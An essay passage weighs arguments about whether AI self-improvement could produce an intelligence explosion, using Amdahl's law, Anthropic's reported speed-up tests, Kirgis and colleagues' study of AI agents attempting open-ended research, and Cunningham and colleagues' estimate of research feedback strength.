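Thorstad accepts that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast for long enough, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Rapid growth often stops. For example, world population had been growing at an increasing rate by 1960, when one famous model implied that it would be infinite by 2026.

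His main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they needed far more labour and money to do it because research productivity fell 18-fold.

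Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't make the remaining ideas any easier to find. But the chip example shows that growth can stay exponential for decades if research effort grows fast enough. Chipmakers had to get most of that effort from outside, by hiring people and raising money. AI research may supply some of its own, because a better model can also be a better researcher. The outcome therefore depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, not on declining productivity alone.

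Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think human brains are near the limit. Both may be right, since the limit could be very high and new factories could still take years to build.

Thorstad also objects that computing power grows much faster than ability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength.

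But the Elo scale is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale. The objection does show that anyone who predicts an explosion has to choose a scale and explain why growth on it matters. We could avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how long a piece of research takes, since hours mean the same thing to everyone.

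### Amdahl's law

A project can slow down even when most of the work gets easier, because the rest may not. Thorstad says that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can become faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This is right if the nine-tenths refers to running time, but nine-tenths of the processes might take up only one minute of an hour's run, and making them instant would hardly help.

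The exact rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Take a job that lasts one hour, and suppose a fraction f of that hour goes on work that someone makes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f hours, and the faster part now takes f/s hours. The whole job is therefore faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This table gives the overall gain for three values of f:

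| Share of the work affected | That part becomes 3 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.5 | 10 |

If a tool speeds up a fifth of the work, improving that speedup from 3 times to 52 times raises the overall speedup only from 1.15 times to 1.24 times. Even an infinitely fast tool would raise it only to 1.25 times. A machine could therefore improve greatly at one part of AI research without much effect on the whole.

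The usual reply is that f isn't fixed, because people can automate the slow part too. If a 52-fold speed-up applied to 99 per cent of the work instead of 90, the overall speed-up would be 34-fold instead of 8.5-fold. Researchers can also reorganise the work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they still do the same job in the same way. If writing a program takes ten minutes rather than a week, a team can write twenty and see which works best, instead of thinking hard beforehand about which one to write.

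This is a good reply if the slow part is work that machines could learn to do, such as choosing experiments. It is less convincing if the slow part is waiting for results. A cleverer model can't make a three-month training run finish sooner by planning it, although a clever plan might make the run unnecessary. Experiments also use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest to experiments and other training that never became part of a product.

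### What companies and outsiders have measured

The speed-ups of 3 and 52 in the table come from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, distinguishes the engineering involved in building an AI model, such as writing code and overseeing training, from the research, such as deciding what to try. The test is a small version of one part of research, running experiments to reach a goal that someone else has set.

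*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic was reporting on its own products. The starting code also presumably left a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on code that engineers have been tuning for years.

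Anthropic also claims that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its main codebase, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It says the number of lines each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

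There is less evidence about research judgement. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which a model saw a research session up to the point where a person had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. This is progress, but the test used only sessions in which the person had made a mistake, so it doesn't show how often the model would have made matters worse when the researcher was right.

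In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This is also the company's own assessment, but this time it counts against a dramatic conclusion. It could still fit with the 52-fold result. By Amdahl's law, if that speed-up applied to half of the work, the whole would go just under twice as fast.

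A similar gap appears in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding increase in downloads. If 180 per cent were typical, Amdahl's law would imply that coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and finding out whether anyone wants it. This estimate is rough, because AI may have encouraged people to write code they never meant to release.

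The most direct test of open-ended research comes from outside the AI companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that its data had changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing them for a conference.

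The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and used hundreds of hours of chip time, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

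The agents also responded poorly to criticism. One of their AI reviewers, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the authors later found. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, and found nearly all the same failures.

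Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also admit they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind, rather than on improving a score someone has already chosen. That share is the f in Amdahl's law. If a company can make most of its progress by raising scores, agents with poor judgement may still speed up that progress a great deal.

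The reviewing results suggest one way to automate the slow part. If a model is better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it, developers could use its reviews as a training score. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or just reject most papers.

### Whether the improvements feed themselves

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that everything depended on whether each improvement led to more or fewer than one further improvement, but nobody could measure how many it led to. Cunningham and colleagues have now tried to estimate something similar, namely whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and chips did not grow.

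They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. On the estimates they use, efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They infer that each time efficiency triples, research becomes so much harder that effort must also triple to keep progress at the same pace. This takes account of Thorstad's point about the pond.

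Tripling efficiency also improves models by about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a 7-point improvement triples effective research effort, progress keeps its pace without extra people or chips. If research effort more than triples, progress accelerates. To keep progress at the same pace, each point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Seven points then multiply research effort by only about 1.9. In their formula, the strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1:

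1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

The first number is the return to research, the second is how much a one-point gain in capability adds to research effort, and the third is how many points the index gains when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. So AI now speeds up its own development, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. It can still improve very quickly because companies keep adding people and chips.

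The 9 per cent estimate is rough because it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported roughly 4 times. If people overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is lower than 9 per cent.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to more than 22 per cent. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may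 now be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

Even a result above 1 wouldn't establish premise 4, which still depends on Chalmers's correlation condition. The feedback depends only on the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and these could accelerate while the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not. For instance, more training might make machines far better than people at optimising code, while a lack of suitable data held them back in other practical work.

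The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one. As that process becomes cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further improvements to the first barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take long and expensive experiments to test.

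### What a rapid change would look like

The evidence so far suggests a strong link from better models to faster engineering and well-defined experiments, a weaker link from these to the pace of AI development, and an uncertain link from that pace to abilities in general. This could change quickly, because under Amdahl's law the overall gain stays small until most of the work is automated. If automated tasks run 52 times faster, automating 20 per cent of the work makes the whole 1.24 times faster, automating 50 per cent makes it 1.96 times faster, and automating 90 per cent makes it 8.5 times faster. A company could therefore see modest effects for years and large ones soon afterwards, without any sudden improvement in the underlying models.

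The clearest sign would be a company making faster progress with the same staff and computing power. Companies rarely hold both constant, so outsiders would have to estimate how much each contributed. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on people, experiments and running AI for research, much of which is secret. They also suggest an experiment that randomly assigns teams different amounts of labour and computing power. It would be expensive, but it would provide better evidence than asking engineers how productive they feel.

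A change in research judgement might show up earlier, in repeats of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with newer models. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, and the agents knew when to abandon a bad idea, the slow part of the work would be shrinking. Premise 4 would need evidence from outside AI research, such as faster progress in medicine or building design, where nobody can run 100,000 tests overnight. If AI research accelerated and those fields didn't, the machines would have become much better at designing AI but not much better at design in general.
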